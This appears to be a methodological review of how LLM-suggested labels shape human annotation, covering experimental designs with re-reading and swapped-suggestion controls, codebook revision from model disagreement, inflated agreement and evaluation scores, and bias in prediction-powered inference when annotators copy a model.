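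Annotators can be inconsistent even when they know the labels well. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "return". Shvets had devised the functions, and labelled every myth three times, five weeks to ten months apart. Kappa between rounds was .47 to .73 for where segments began, but only .17 to .29 for their labels. In two of the myths, a function often began a step earlier or later in one round than in another.

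The functions had names but no definitions, so a codebook that defined them might produce more stable labels. Shvets also proposes treating human labels that are as stable as their boundaries as a possible sign that a model produced them. Data from one person is not enough evidence for this, especially since a good codebook is supposed to make labels stable.

Some judgements change much less on re-reading. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Because the amount of revision varies so much between tasks, a project needs its own re-reading control and can't rely on a figure from another study.

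### Protecting the first label

The *WhoSaidIt* project also showed model output only after annotators had made a first judgement. In each of 11 languages, one annotator labelled speakers' characteristics. A senior expert then checked a random selection of labels and some of those that differed from a model's. In doubtful cases, the expert kept the annotator's label.

This order keeps annotators from anchoring their first label on a suggestion for that text. Some model influence remains, because GPT-4o had helped the team refine its guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disagreements with older labels also largely determined which texts the annotators relabelled. He and colleagues similarly use disagreement among models to find rules that need revising.

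The revised label is much less protected from the model's influence, because the expert reviewed disagreements with the model and could have deferred to it. The rule for doubtful cases made this less likely. The paper doesn't report how many labels the expert changed or how many of those changes favoured the model. Users can't work this out from the finished dataset, which gives only one final label for each attribute. Even with both the original and revised labels, the model's influence would be hard to isolate, because the annotator and the expert might have disagreed anyway.

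### A design with five groups

A stronger test would add a re-reading control and a swapped suggestion to the two-stage design. Every annotator would first label a set of comments alone and write a one-sentence reason for each label. The researchers would then randomly assign annotators to five groups. All of them would see the comments and their own labels again, with different additions:

- **Re-reading only:** nothing else.
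- **Label only:** the model's label.
- **Rationale only:** the model's rationale, edited so that it doesn't name a label.
- **Both:** the model's label and rationale.
- **Swapped:** a different label with an equally fluent rationale for it.

Finally, everyone would label new comments without any model output.

Annotators should reconsider all their labels. If the software showed them again only the comments they had labeled differently from the model, they might guess that those labels were wrong. Each annotator should also stay in one group throughout, because anything they learned from the model's rationales could affect their work in the re-reading group.

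The swapped label should fit the comment poorly without being absurd, and unexposed annotators could rate how well candidate labels fit beforehand. "Cost" might work for the library comment, since a model could argue that families would have to pay for somewhere to study. Because these suggestions are deliberately misleading, the researchers should tell the annotators about them afterwards and keep the resulting labels out of the dataset.

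*Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020) provides a partial precedent. Participants decided how to allocate kidneys to patients and received staged assessments that supposedly came from an AI. In one experiment the assessments had little effect, possibly because participants had already made ten decisions and formed their own rules. Annotators who have just labelled a set of comments might be similarly reluctant to change their labels. A low rate of following the swapped suggestion is therefore a sign of good judgement only if annotators follow the genuine one more often.

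The table shows what different explanations predict. "More" means annotators switch to the suggested label more often than the re-reading group does unprompted.

| What causes the revisions | Label only | Rationale only | Both | Swapped | New comments without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second reading | Same | Same | Same | Same | No difference between groups |
| Deference to the model | More | Same or slightly more | More | More | Old habits return, or the label spreads to comments that don't support it |
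| Fluent writing | Same | More | More | More | Old habits return |
| Clarification | Same or slightly more | More | More | Same | The new reading appears where the comment supports it |

The label-only group is the hardest to interpret, because an annotator who sees only the word "safety" might defer to it or might reread the comment to look for danger. Real results would probably mix several of these patterns, so the groups are more useful for estimating the size of each influence than for choosing a single explanation.

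In this example with invented numbers, each group has 100 cases that the annotator first labeled "education". The model's label is "safety" and the swapped label is "cost".

| Group (invented numbers) | Moved to "safety" | Moved to "cost" |
|---|---|---|
| Re-reading only | 12% | 3% |
| Label only | 20% | 3% |
| Rationale only | 34% | 3% |
| Both | 40% | 2% |
| Swapped | 10% | 13% |

If researchers had only the group that saw both the label and the rationale, they might credit the model with all of the 40% who moved to "safety". But 12% would have moved after re-reading alone, so the model's output accounts for 28 points. The swapped suggestion raised the share moving to "cost" from 3% to 13%, so a fluent case for a poor label is worth 10 points. If deference and fluent writing have the same effect when the label is "safety", the part that depends on how well the label fits the comment is

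$$(40 - 12) - (13 - 3) = 18 \text{ points}$$

This is about 64% of the model's effect. It is a rough estimate of clarification and may be too high, because people may defer more readily to a label that already seems plausible. With 100 cases per group, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, even if every case comes from a different annotator. Using several cases from each person would probably widen it, so a real study would need many more annotators.

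The new comments would help to check the estimate. Some should describe a danger without naming it, such as an unlit path, and others should mention only an inconvenience. Suppose, again with invented figures, that annotators who had seen both label and rationale apply "safety" to 58% of the implied-danger comments, compared with 40% in the re-reading group, and that both groups apply it to about 10% of the inconvenience comments. This pattern would suggest that the annotators who saw the label and rationale had learned to notice implied danger. If they also applied "safety" to 28% of the inconvenience comments, they would seem to have picked up a habit of using the label. Unexposed annotators would still have to judge whether the codebook allows implied dangers to count, in line with the four signs of clarification.

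### Notes and think-aloud records

Comparing counts between groups can't explain why a particular annotator revised a particular label, so it makes sense to ask her. The notes in Najera and colleagues' study suggest that a phrase mattered for one comment and a quote for another.

However, notes may be unreliable because the instructions asked the annotator to explain what had prompted each change, and the annotator may not have known. Wu's participants readily justified choices they had never made. The five annotators whom Markiewicz and colleagues interviewed had noticed some changes between rounds that they didn't fully understand.

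People's opinions of advice may also differ from how they act on it. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), participants ranked investments and could change their ranking after seeing an AI's. Those who started further from the AI's ranking tended to move further toward it (a correlation of .40), but also tended to rate its advice as less correct (−.23). They had more room to move, which may explain part of the larger shift. Still, an annotator who writes that she found the model's suggestion unconvincing may have moved toward it.

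A note is more useful if researchers can compare it with a reason the annotator gave earlier. For *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators decide whether one statement made another true, false or neither, and write a reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged everyone's reasons, including their own, without names attached. With no model involved, they no longer accepted about 11% of their own labels and reasons.

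In one item, the first statement was that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator had labelled the second statement false because the text gave the price in cents, not dollars. In the later round, this annotator rejected that reason after seeing a colleague's, which pointed out that the text gave only the lowest price. Two others still accepted the original reason. The revision is probably clarification, because a feature of the text that the colleague pointed out explains it. The revision should be treated the same way if the point had come from a model's rationale.

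Researchers can make a similar check with supporting quotes. If an annotator changes her label and cites a new passage that the model's rationale quoted, the rationale may well have led her to it. If she changes the label but keeps the same quote, she may only have changed her wording or her view of the same passage. Najera and colleagues collected quotes at both stages, so their data would allow this comparison.

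In a think-aloud study, annotators say what they are thinking as they work, and the recording preserves the order of events. An annotator who mentions the bus stop and then starts to consider "safety" gives better evidence of clarification than one who selects "safety" and then looks for support. But talking may make annotators more careful than they would be when working through hundreds of comments. Annotators also can't report influences they haven't noticed, so recordings are a poor way to detect anchoring.

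After several subjective texts in a row, one of Gailit and colleagues' annotators thought they might have subconsciously begun to look for signs of objectivity, and so rated the next texts as more objective. Researchers could test this by changing the order of the texts. Similarly, if an annotator says that a rationale's sentence about the bus stop changed her mind, researchers can remove that sentence and see whether other annotators still switch to "safety".

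## Clarifying the codebook instead of the individual label

When a model's rationale exposes an ambiguous rule, the team can rewrite the rule instead of leaving each annotator to revise her own labels. It can then give the new codebook to annotators who have seen no model output. If the new rule is clearer, they should agree with one another more than annotators who use the old codebook. This applies one of the four signs of clarification, that unexposed annotators accept the revision when someone states it as a rule.

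### From an ambiguous rule to new labels

The model's rationale for labelling the bus stop comment "safety" is that the writer implies a danger to the children. But the codebook's definition covers comments that argue closure would expose people to danger, and it doesn't specify whether implying the danger is enough.

The team decides that a hint is enough and adds a rule:

> Apply "safety" when a comment describes people in a dangerous place or situation, even if the writer does not mention the danger. Do not apply it when closure would only require more time or effort from people.

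The team then tries the rule on new comments. One resident writes, "My mother would have to cross the ring road to reach the next branch." Under the old definition, some annotators would choose "safety" and others "access", but the new rule favours "safety". Another resident complains that the next branch is two buses away. The only burden there is time, so "safety" doesn't apply.

To measure the effect, the team recruits unexposed annotators and randomly gives half the old codebook and half the new one. Suppose pairs of annotators agree on 68% of comments with the old codebook and 82% with the new one. Neither deference to a model nor a second reading can explain the difference, because the annotators saw no model labels and read each comment only once.

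Even with the rule, the bus stop comment still contains two arguments, and a clearer definition of "safety" doesn't show which is the main one.

### Two earlier versions

Discussion between annotators can also expose unclear rules. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied which disagreements crowdworkers could settle by talking. Workers judged whether a text was sarcastic in one task and whether a text expressed a particular relation in the other, which had objectively right answers.

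Workers first labelled the texts on their own and highlighted their evidence. The software then put the workers in groups of three, with one dissenter for each disputed text. After two rounds of written discussion, each worker privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". Nobody saw the others' final choices until everyone had decided, so workers had less reason to go along with the group.

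Whether a group settled a case depended on how much and why its members first disagreed, and on how much and how well they discussed it. Schaekermann and colleagues had workers pick the reasons for disagreement from a list that included fuzzy definitions, missing context, contradictory evidence, easily missed details and personal taste. Of these, only fuzzy definitions are clearly a fault in the codebook. No definition can supply missing context, and a rule that settles a matter of taste just hides the disagreement. A team revising a codebook also needs something like the "irresolvable" option, or it will write a rule even where both readings are fair.

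OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a similar process with a model in place of the other annotators. Policy experts label a small set of examples according to a written content policy. GPT-4 then labels the same examples using the policy, without access to the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts prompt GPT-4 to explain its labels, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify it. They repeat GPT-4's labeling and their own review until they are satisfied.

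OpenAI said this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours. The experts label the examples before GPT-4 does, so their labels are independent. The repetition is riskier, because a team that keeps rewriting a policy until GPT-4 gives the expected labels may end up with one that fits only those few examples. Fang and colleagues recommend keeping gold-labelled items strictly apart from the examples in a prompt, and a policy team could likewise test its final wording on examples it hasn't used.

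### Learning from experts' reasons

He and colleagues took new rules from experts' explanations of difficult cases. Two education experts had spent six months, and by their own estimates about 300 hours each, on a codebook of 29 things that maths tutors do, such as giving a hint or prompting a correction. The researchers went back to the earliest version and tried to improve it with a few hours of expert work.

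They began by measuring how much six LLMs from different companies disagreed about each of a tutor's utterances:

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$, and $n$ is the number of models. $D$ is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they all choose different labels. With six models, a five-to-one split gives 0.25, an even split between two labels 0.39, and an even split among three labels 0.61.

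The researchers averaged these scores to rank the labels by disagreement. They chose 12 target labels from the upper, middle and lower parts of the ranking. For each one, they picked ten utterances that at least one model had given that label. They favoured utterances that brought in new rival labels, and used $D$ to break ties. Each expert received 60 of the resulting 120 utterances.

The experts read each utterance in its conversation, chose a label from the full codebook and wrote down their reason. They saw neither the models' labels nor the target label for which the utterance had been selected. An expert who knew that an utterance had been selected as a possible case of "giving a hint" might have looked for a hint in it.

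GPT-5.6 Sol then rewrote the entries for the 24 labels that the experts had used. Its prompt allowed it to take rules only from the experts' reasons and required it to cite the reasons behind each change. If the experts' reasons implied different rules, the new entry had to mention the conflict.

He and colleagues compared this method with several alternatives. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed new entries based on the models' disagreements, and the experts approved, edited or rejected them. In another, it used the disagreements to write six questions for each label, such as how to treat an utterance that does several things at once. The experts answered without seeing the transcripts or the models' labels, and GPT-5.6 Sol used their answers to revise the codebook. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol's proposed entries without expert input.

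To score each codebook, they had the six LLMs apply it to 4,032 utterances from other sessions, combined the models' labels, and compared the combined labels with labels the experts had agreed on. The ranges in the table cover different versions of the same method.

| Codebook | Accuracy of LLM labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest version | 53.4% | |
| Revised by the LLM alone | 53.1% | None |
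| Experts check the LLM's revisions | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer questions | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label cases and explain | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' final version | 57.8% | About 300 hours, including labelling |

The experts' explanations helped most with the labels the models had disagreed on. For the ten labels with the most disagreement, F1 rose from .295 to .568, compared with .429 for the experts' final codebook.

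Checking the LLM's revisions achieved very little. Like an annotator reviewing a pre-filled label, an expert reviewing a drafted rule may approve things she wouldn't have written. One expert finished six entries in 26 minutes and changed 223 words, while the other took 80 minutes and changed 1,293. The comparison with the other methods isn't entirely fair, because checking came first and involved different target labels. By the time the experts labelled cases, they had practised on the other two methods.

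The comparison with six months' work is even less fair. The experts did all these tasks after finishing the project, so, as He and colleagues acknowledge, their three hours drew on everything they had learned, including from labelling the utterances in the test set. The researchers also didn't have the LLM rewrite the experts' final codebook, which would have shown how much of the gain came from wording that suits models. The result is good evidence that experienced annotators can pass on their judgement by explaining a small number of hard cases, but it doesn't show that a new team could skip the six months.

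Only LLMs applied the revised codebooks, so the experiment can't show whether people would agree more. He and colleagues warn that a codebook optimised for LLMs may be less readable or useful to people.

### Clearer rules and unexposed annotators

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested a revised codebook on people. Its central idea is that much apparent annotator error comes from ambiguous texts or rules. If so, LLMs should disagree most about the texts that divide people, and a clearer codebook should raise agreement among people and between people and LLMs. The paper also predicted that recent LLMs would agree with careful coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and that crowdworkers would agree with the coders less.

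The data came from the 14 political science studies, with one yes-or-no concept and 100 texts from each. The three coders were the paper's authors, who worked separately and did not practise or discuss difficult cases.

The LLMs disagreed most on the texts that divided the coders. The paper measures disagreement with Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of annotators who answer "yes". It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly. Among the 13 LLMs, impurity averaged about 0.08 on texts where the coders were unanimous and about 0.24 on the rest. General features of the texts, such as rare words, negation and hedging, were weak predictors of disagreement, although longer texts divided the coders more. Difficulty seems to depend on how a particular text fits a particular rule.

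One task was to decide whether speeches at the United Nations framed climate change as a security threat. The codebook listed "existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction" as borderline, but didn't specify their label. In a speech about the Maldives, the speaker said environmental damage was threatening "the very survival of our people". Under a later version of the codebook, such language counts only if the speaker presents a direct threat and conveys urgency. The speaker also said climate change "is happening now", so "yes" seems the better label, but annotators could still disagree about how urgent that is.

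The researchers tested relabelling on a different task, deciding whether advice to US leaders during Cold War crises was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. One of the three coders wrote a more detailed codebook, and all three relabelled the same 100 texts. Alpha among the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent LLMs reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders, while two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

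The paper doesn't report whether the coders had seen the models' labels before they relabelled the texts. Either way, they had some exposure, since they were running the study and one of them had written the new rules. They had also read all the texts before, and the study didn't control for the effect of rereading. Gailit and colleagues' annotators agreed more on a second reading even without new rules, so some of the rise in alpha might have happened anyway.

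An experiment with crowdworkers avoids most of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 10 workers to the original codebook and 12 to the revised one. Everyone labelled the same 20 texts: the 10 on which the LLMs had disagreed most and the 10 on which they had disagreed least. The workers saw no model output, and the survey blocked copying and pasting to make it harder to consult a chatbot.

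| | Original codebook | Revised codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Average Gini impurity among workers | 0.418 | 0.288 |
| Agreement between two workers (calculated from the row above) | 54% | 69% |
| Alpha among workers | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Agreement with the three coders | 60% | 66% |

The fall in Gini impurity was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but the rise in agreement with the coders was not (p = 0.167). This study is the closest anyone has come to the test in the library example, and it supports the basic claim that people who have never seen a model's answers agree more when the codebook is clearer. But it covers only one task and 22 workers. The significance test also compares texts without accounting for the same few people having labelled all of them, so one or two careless workers in the first group could explain some of the difference.

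It's also hard to tell which changes helped. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the revision added clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. Yet the paper's appendix has almost the same definition and rules for both versions, and the main printed difference is four example passages. The researchers had limited the original rules to ten words each, but the printed rules for this task are much longer, so the appendix may show revised rules in both places. The examples could well have helped by themselves. One is a prediction that the Dominican dictator Trujillo will stay in power as long as the army supports him, which shows that a text can mention the army and still be mainly about politics.

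Nothing in the paper suggests that a model's rationale prompted this revision, so each study covers only part of the idea. He and colleagues used disagreements between models to revise a codebook but didn't give it to unexposed people, while the crowdworker study tested a revision that may not have involved models.

### Whose concept the rule expresses

A codebook revised around a model's confusions may define labels the way the model does. Annotators who follow it would then converge on the model's labels without seeing any of its output. Hiding the model's suggestions would not prevent this and could conceal the problem, because the annotators' labels would look like independent confirmation of the model's.

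A rule that everyone applies in the same way can still miss what the project wanted to measure, and higher agreement can't rule this out. If the library team had adopted the opposite rule, that "safety" applies only when the writer mentions a danger, agreement might have risen just as much. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* makes a similar point about labelling every unclear text "no", which may raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

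The seriousness of the risk depends largely on who settles the ambiguity. When an LLM revised the tutoring codebook alone, the resulting labels matched the experts' no better than before. In a preliminary study, He and colleagues revised the codebook using labels that models agreed on in place of experts' answers. Accuracy on a separate set of 586 utterances fell from 55.0% to 48.7% with one method and to 51.2% with another. The models' concepts evidently differed from the experts', and a team that let a model fill the gaps in the codebook would have moved away from what the experts meant.

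The revision for the Cold War task looks safer because its examples came from the original 2022 study. With the revised codebook, the three coders disagreed with that study's annotations about as often as they disagreed with each other. If the new rules had led them to code a different concept, they should have disagreed with the original annotations more often than with each other.

Models can also influence a codebook through the questions they generate, even when experts supply all the answers. Both tutoring experts gave the LLM's questions the highest rating for helping them notice distinctions they hadn't considered. One wrote that she was "amazed at how deeply the questions made me think". Different models might have led them to notice different distinctions.

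Some evidence suggests that texts that confuse models also confuse people. Five political scientists who specialised in the relevant subjects labelled texts from two of the 14 studies. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the LLMs mostly agreed, compared with 60% on texts that divided the LLMs. The comparison is rough because it covers only 40 texts, but it suggests that when models disagree about a text, experts often find it difficult too. Disagreement between models can't reveal a rule that every model misreads in the same way. Such misreadings were probably uncommon in these two tasks, though, because the specialists matched the LLMs about 90% of the time on texts where the LLMs agreed.

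A project can check a particular rule by asking domain experts to judge it without knowing its source. The library team could show three versions of the "safety" rule to experts who have seen no model output: the one prompted by the model's rationale, its opposite, and one that colleagues wrote after discussing only disagreements between people. An editor should first put all three into the same style, so that the wording doesn't reveal which is which. The experts would then choose the version that best fits the project's purpose. If they liked the opposite rule just as much as the team's, the team's only reason to prefer its own would be the model's suggestion.

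The team should also have experts label a set of comments before anyone revises the codebook, then see where the new rule takes unexposed annotators. In this invented example, agreement between annotators rises equally in both cases:

| Agreement of unexposed annotators | Old rule | New rule, first case | New rule, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| With each other | 68% | 82% | 82% |
| With experts' earlier labels | 70% | 80% | 61% |
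| With the model | 65% | 77% | 86% |

In the first case, the rule has brought annotators closer to what the experts already meant, and the model's labels happen to be close to that too. In the second, it has brought them closer to the model and further from the experts, as we would expect if the rule had imported the model's concept. The experts' earlier labels could have been inconsistent, though, and they might prefer the new rule on reflection, so the team should also use the blind comparison.

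Sometimes the experts will split between a rule and its opposite because both are defensible. The team can then leave the ambiguity in place and report a range, as *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes. If 30 of 100 comments clearly argue from safety and another 15 could go either way, the share arguing from safety is between 30% and 45%. If the codebook had counted implied dangers, the team might have reported 45%, or 30% if it had excluded them, with high agreement among annotators either way.

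## What dependent labels do to agreement, evaluation and training

Researchers usually treat agreement between annotators as a sign that their labels are reliable, which makes sense if the annotators worked separately. But if the same model advised all of them, agreement can rise even though nobody read the items any better, and anyone who later uses the labels to test or train a model inherits the problem.

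### Agreement without better reading

The following calculation is an illustration made for this report. Two annotators decide whether "safety" applies to each library comment. Each copies the model's label with probability $\lambda$, regardless of the comment or what the other annotator does, and otherwise labels as she would alone. Let $a$ be how often the labels they would give alone agree with each other, and $m$ how often one of those labels agrees with the model's.

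Both annotators copy on a share $\lambda^2$ of the comments, and there they always agree. Exactly one copies on a share $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$, and there they agree at rate $m$. Neither copies on the rest, and there they agree at rate $a$. Their overall agreement is

$$\lambda^2 + 2\lambda(1-\lambda)m + (1-\lambda)^2 a$$

With $a = 0.70$, $m = 0.65$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, agreement is $0.360 + 0.312 + 0.112 = 0.784$. If the model and the annotators each apply "safety" to half the comments, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The annotators' own readings are no better than before; the annotators just used them less often.

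Kappa would rise slightly, to 0.42, even if the model chose its labels by flipping a coin ($m = 0.50$).

Kappa can stay the same even when annotators copy some of the model's labels. At $\lambda = 0.25$, a quarter of their labels are copies and their agreement with the model has risen from 65% to 74%, but they agree with each other exactly 70% of the time, as they did without suggestions.

Real annotators probably copy more on hard comments, which inflates agreement further. Suppose half the comments are easy ($a = 0.86$, $m = 0.80$) and half are hard ($a = 0.54$, $m = 0.50$), which gives the same averages as before. If annotators copy 40% of the time on easy comments and 80% on hard ones, overall agreement is 0.84 and kappa is 0.68. All of the increase comes from the hard comments, where the original disagreement was most informative to researchers.

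Schroeder and colleagues think researchers can still cite agreement between assisted annotators as a sign of reliability if they are confident that the model applies each label more accurately than people do. That is hard to establish on a subjective task. A project that saves the labels annotators chose before seeing the model's can avoid this problem by calculating agreement from those earlier labels.

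### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

Under the same assumptions, the model agrees with an assisted annotator at rate $\lambda + (1-\lambda)m$. A model that matches independent annotators 65% of the time would therefore match annotators who copy it 60% of the time at a rate of 86%. Schroeder and colleagues measured this kind of inflation in GPT-4, whose average F1 rose from .47 to .79. They acknowledge that nobody recommends testing a model on labels it influenced, but expect the practice to become more common as projects ask people to "approve" a model's output.

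The inflation can also make the worse of two models score higher, so a team choosing by score would pick it. Suppose a second model matches independent annotators 75% of the time and agrees with the first model 70% of the time. Against the assisted labels it scores $0.6 \times 0.70 + 0.4 \times 0.75$, or 72%, compared with 86% for the first model.

A low score can also be informative. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a model may be applying a different concept when it consistently labels differently from people who agree with one another. GPT-4 may have used a different definition of "Health Education & Support" from the crowdworkers. After the workers saw its suggestions, their labels moved toward its version of the category, and a researcher with only the assisted labels would have had little reason to suspect a difference.

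Even with independent human labels, an average score can miss errors that matter. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) finds that LLM labels introduce spurious statistical patterns into analyses of online conversations, such as escalation when someone addresses another person as "you". Agreement with human labels didn't reveal the problem, and correcting for the LLMs' measured error rates didn't fix it. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends measuring a model's errors separately for each label and checking how they distort the final analysis, instead of relying on average accuracy. Both checks need a sample of human labels that the model hasn't influenced, because an error that annotators copy from the model is counted as a correct label.

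Scoring a model on labels it influenced is acceptable in some cases. If reviewers are recording how many people died in an attack and check each figure against the news report, it matters little that they saw the model's figure first. If a company only wants to know how often its reviewers accept a suggested label, the acceptance rate measures that directly. Rejections can also give an upper bound on accuracy. If reviewers reject 12% of a model's labels and are right each time, the model's accuracy is at most 88%, but the acceptance rate doesn't show how far below 88% it is.

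### Correcting a model with a human sample

A city with thousands of comments might have a model label them all and have people label a small sample to correct for its mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a general way to do this. The method gives valid confidence intervals for averages, medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, whatever model made the predictions.

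For the share of comments labelled "safety", the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(X_i) - Y_i\bigr)$$

The first term is the share of the $N$ comments without human labels that the model marks as "safety". The second term, called the rectifier, is the average difference between the model's labels $f(X_i)$ and the human labels $Y_i$ on the $n$ comments that people labelled. If the model marks 30% of comments as "safety" but overshoots the human sample by 20 points, the estimate is 10%. The 95% confidence interval is

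$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n} + \frac{\hat\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the two variances are those of the model's errors and of its labels. Since $n$ is much smaller than $N$, the width depends mainly on the errors, and an accurate model gives a narrow interval.

In the basic version of the method, both sets of comments must be random samples from the same population, and the model must be independent of them, for example because it was trained on other data. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), which applies the method to survey answers simulated by LLMs, states the same conditions. The human labels must also be a gold standard, and copying breaks this requirement even if the project meets the others.

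The size of the resulting bias follows from the formula, although this derivation does not come from Angelopoulos and colleagues. Let $p$ be the share of comments that independent annotators would label "safety" and $q$ the share that the model does. If annotators copy the model with probability $\lambda$, whatever the comment, the difference between their label and the model's is zero whenever they copy. The average difference shrinks from $q - p$ to $(1-\lambda)(q-p)$, and the expected estimate becomes

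$$q - (1-\lambda)(q-p) = p + \lambda(q-p)$$

The bias is $\lambda(q-p)$. With $p = 10\%$, $q = 30\%$ and $\lambda = 0.7$, the estimate is 24% instead of 10%.

The confidence interval gives no warning of this. Suppose people label 500 comments, the model labels another 10,000, and its errors consist of adding "safety" to 22% of all comments and missing it on 2%. These are the estimates with their 95% margins:

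| | Human sample alone | Human sample and model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent labels | 10% ± 2.6 points | 10% ± 4.0 points |
| Annotators copy 70% of the time | 24% ± 3.7 points | 24% ± 2.5 points |

The copied labels give the narrowest interval in the table, and it lies entirely above 20%. It is a valid interval for how often assisted annotators choose "safety", which isn't what the city wanted to know. The human sample alone has the same bias, so dropping the model from the calculation afterwards wouldn't remove it.

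Copying also makes a poor model look useful, because adding its predictions narrows the confidence interval, whereas with independent labels it would widen it. Inaccurate predictions can make the original method worse than using human labels alone, so *PPI++* (2023) offers a version that adapts to the predictions' quality. But if this version estimates quality from copied labels, it will presumably give the model too much weight.

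A model can still help choose which comments people label, as long as they don't see its answers. In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) use an LLM's confidence to make this choice. Their method needed over 25% fewer human labels on three tasks, covering politeness, stance and bias. *"You" Is Not Toxic* also recommends using the LLM to guide the selection and people's labels to determine the result.

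### The case for keeping disagreement

Prediction-powered inference treats the human label as the standard, but a single standard may hide several defensible readings on an interpretive task. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, argue that the whole field makes this mistake. They screened 30,897 papers from seven computing conferences and analysed 346 from 2020 to 2025 on how people or models produce labels.

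Munir and colleagues describe a shift from people writing labels to "human-as-verifier" workflows, in which people audit a machine's labels. As datasets grow to millions of items, people can check only a few of them. Munir and colleagues think this preserves the appearance of human oversight while removing most of the human judgement.

Munir and colleagues argue for keeping disagreement because it often reflects who the annotators are. One study they cite found that people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. In another, changing the makeup of a simulated jury changed 14% of decisions about whether content was toxic. A majority vote can erase such differences, and projects score higher on measures such as alpha when they remove annotators who see things differently. Munir and colleagues want projects to keep the distribution of labels along with annotators'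 reasons, and to let experts from the affected communities overrule automated labels.

Shared suggestions make this harder, because they can remove a disagreement before anyone counts the votes.

The review is weaker on how much people anchor on suggestions. It says that they do in one sentence, with six citations and no effect size. The cited studies are older than most of the experiments with LLM suggestions, and at least two mainly address other questions. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) tested how accurate people think a classifier is, and found that they underrate it when its mistakes are on easy sentences. *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2024) tested whether people mark faces in videos better with an AI that suggests many possible faces or one that suggests only likely ones.

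A third study gives mixed support. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021), 18 clinicians each spent about eight hours matching terms in medical notes to a vocabulary of over 400,000 concepts. They generally noticed when none of the recommended concepts fitted and searched for a better one. When the software had already marked terms for them, they still corrected wrong concepts, but they accepted some terms that shouldn't have been marked and added fewer of their own, even though they believed they were being thorough.

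The review is probably right that checking a machine's labels differs from producing labels, but Schroeder and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence of how different the two are.

Some of the review's material also complicates the case for keeping disagreement. Annotators of hate speech in conflict zones disagreed in up to 71% of cases, and Munir and colleagues say that discussion among local experts can resolve this by supplying missing context. If a disagreement ends once everyone knows the context, it was partly caused by a fault in the task. They also screened titles and abstracts by keeping papers that two of three reviewers wanted to include, which is sensible when a team needs one decision.

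Even independent labels may not be honest. The review describes workers who guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. Their labels could converge without a model, and hiding the model's suggestions would not prevent that.

### When convergence is an improvement

Convergence does least harm when the disagreement it removes is mostly error. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, crowdworkers who used the original codebook for the Cold War texts agreed barely more than chance (alpha = 0.05). Preserving all their disagreement would mainly preserve confusion about the rules.

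A model can also be more accurate than the annotators. Suppose every comment has a right answer, which unaided annotators find 60% of the time and the model finds 90% of the time. A majority vote of five unaided annotators whose errors are independent is right about 68% of the time. A single annotator who copies the model on a random 70% of comments is right 81% of the time, with a fifth of the labour. *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling* (2021) reports a real but smaller gain, with participants 6% more accurate when a predictive model showed them the most probable labels.

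This is a good argument for using the model, but it gives the project little reason to pay annotators to copy the model's labels. Using those labels directly would be right 90% of the time and cost less. The annotators would be more useful independently labelling a random sample, which could show whether the model is still right 90% of the time on this year's comments. The exception is an annotator who can tell the model's good suggestions from its bad ones, because her labels would be more accurate than either the model's or her own unaided ones.

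The argument also applies only where there is a right answer, so it covers the library comment's stance but not its main argument. If a team still wants everyone to apply one reading consistently, it should write that reading into the codebook, where others can see and dispute it, instead of letting the model's suggestions determine the reading for each item.

### From assisted labels to the next model

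Labels often become training data, so a model's influence on annotators can carry over to the next model. Suppose a city trains a new model on last year's assisted labels. The new model learns to apply "safety" as broadly as last year's annotators did, and its suggestions then guide this year's annotators.

Levy and colleagues warned in 2021 that this could become a dangerous feedback loop, in which models grow more confident in their own mistakes. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of how LLMs choose and label training data, adds that a model's performance may look artificially high in such a loop. Both describe a risk and don't measure it. The evidence for each step varies:

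| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Suggestions pull labels toward the model's | Shown in randomised experiments |
| The model scores higher against those labels | Shown by Schroeder and colleagues |
| People repeat a model's errors after it has gone | Shown by Vicente and Matute, for images |
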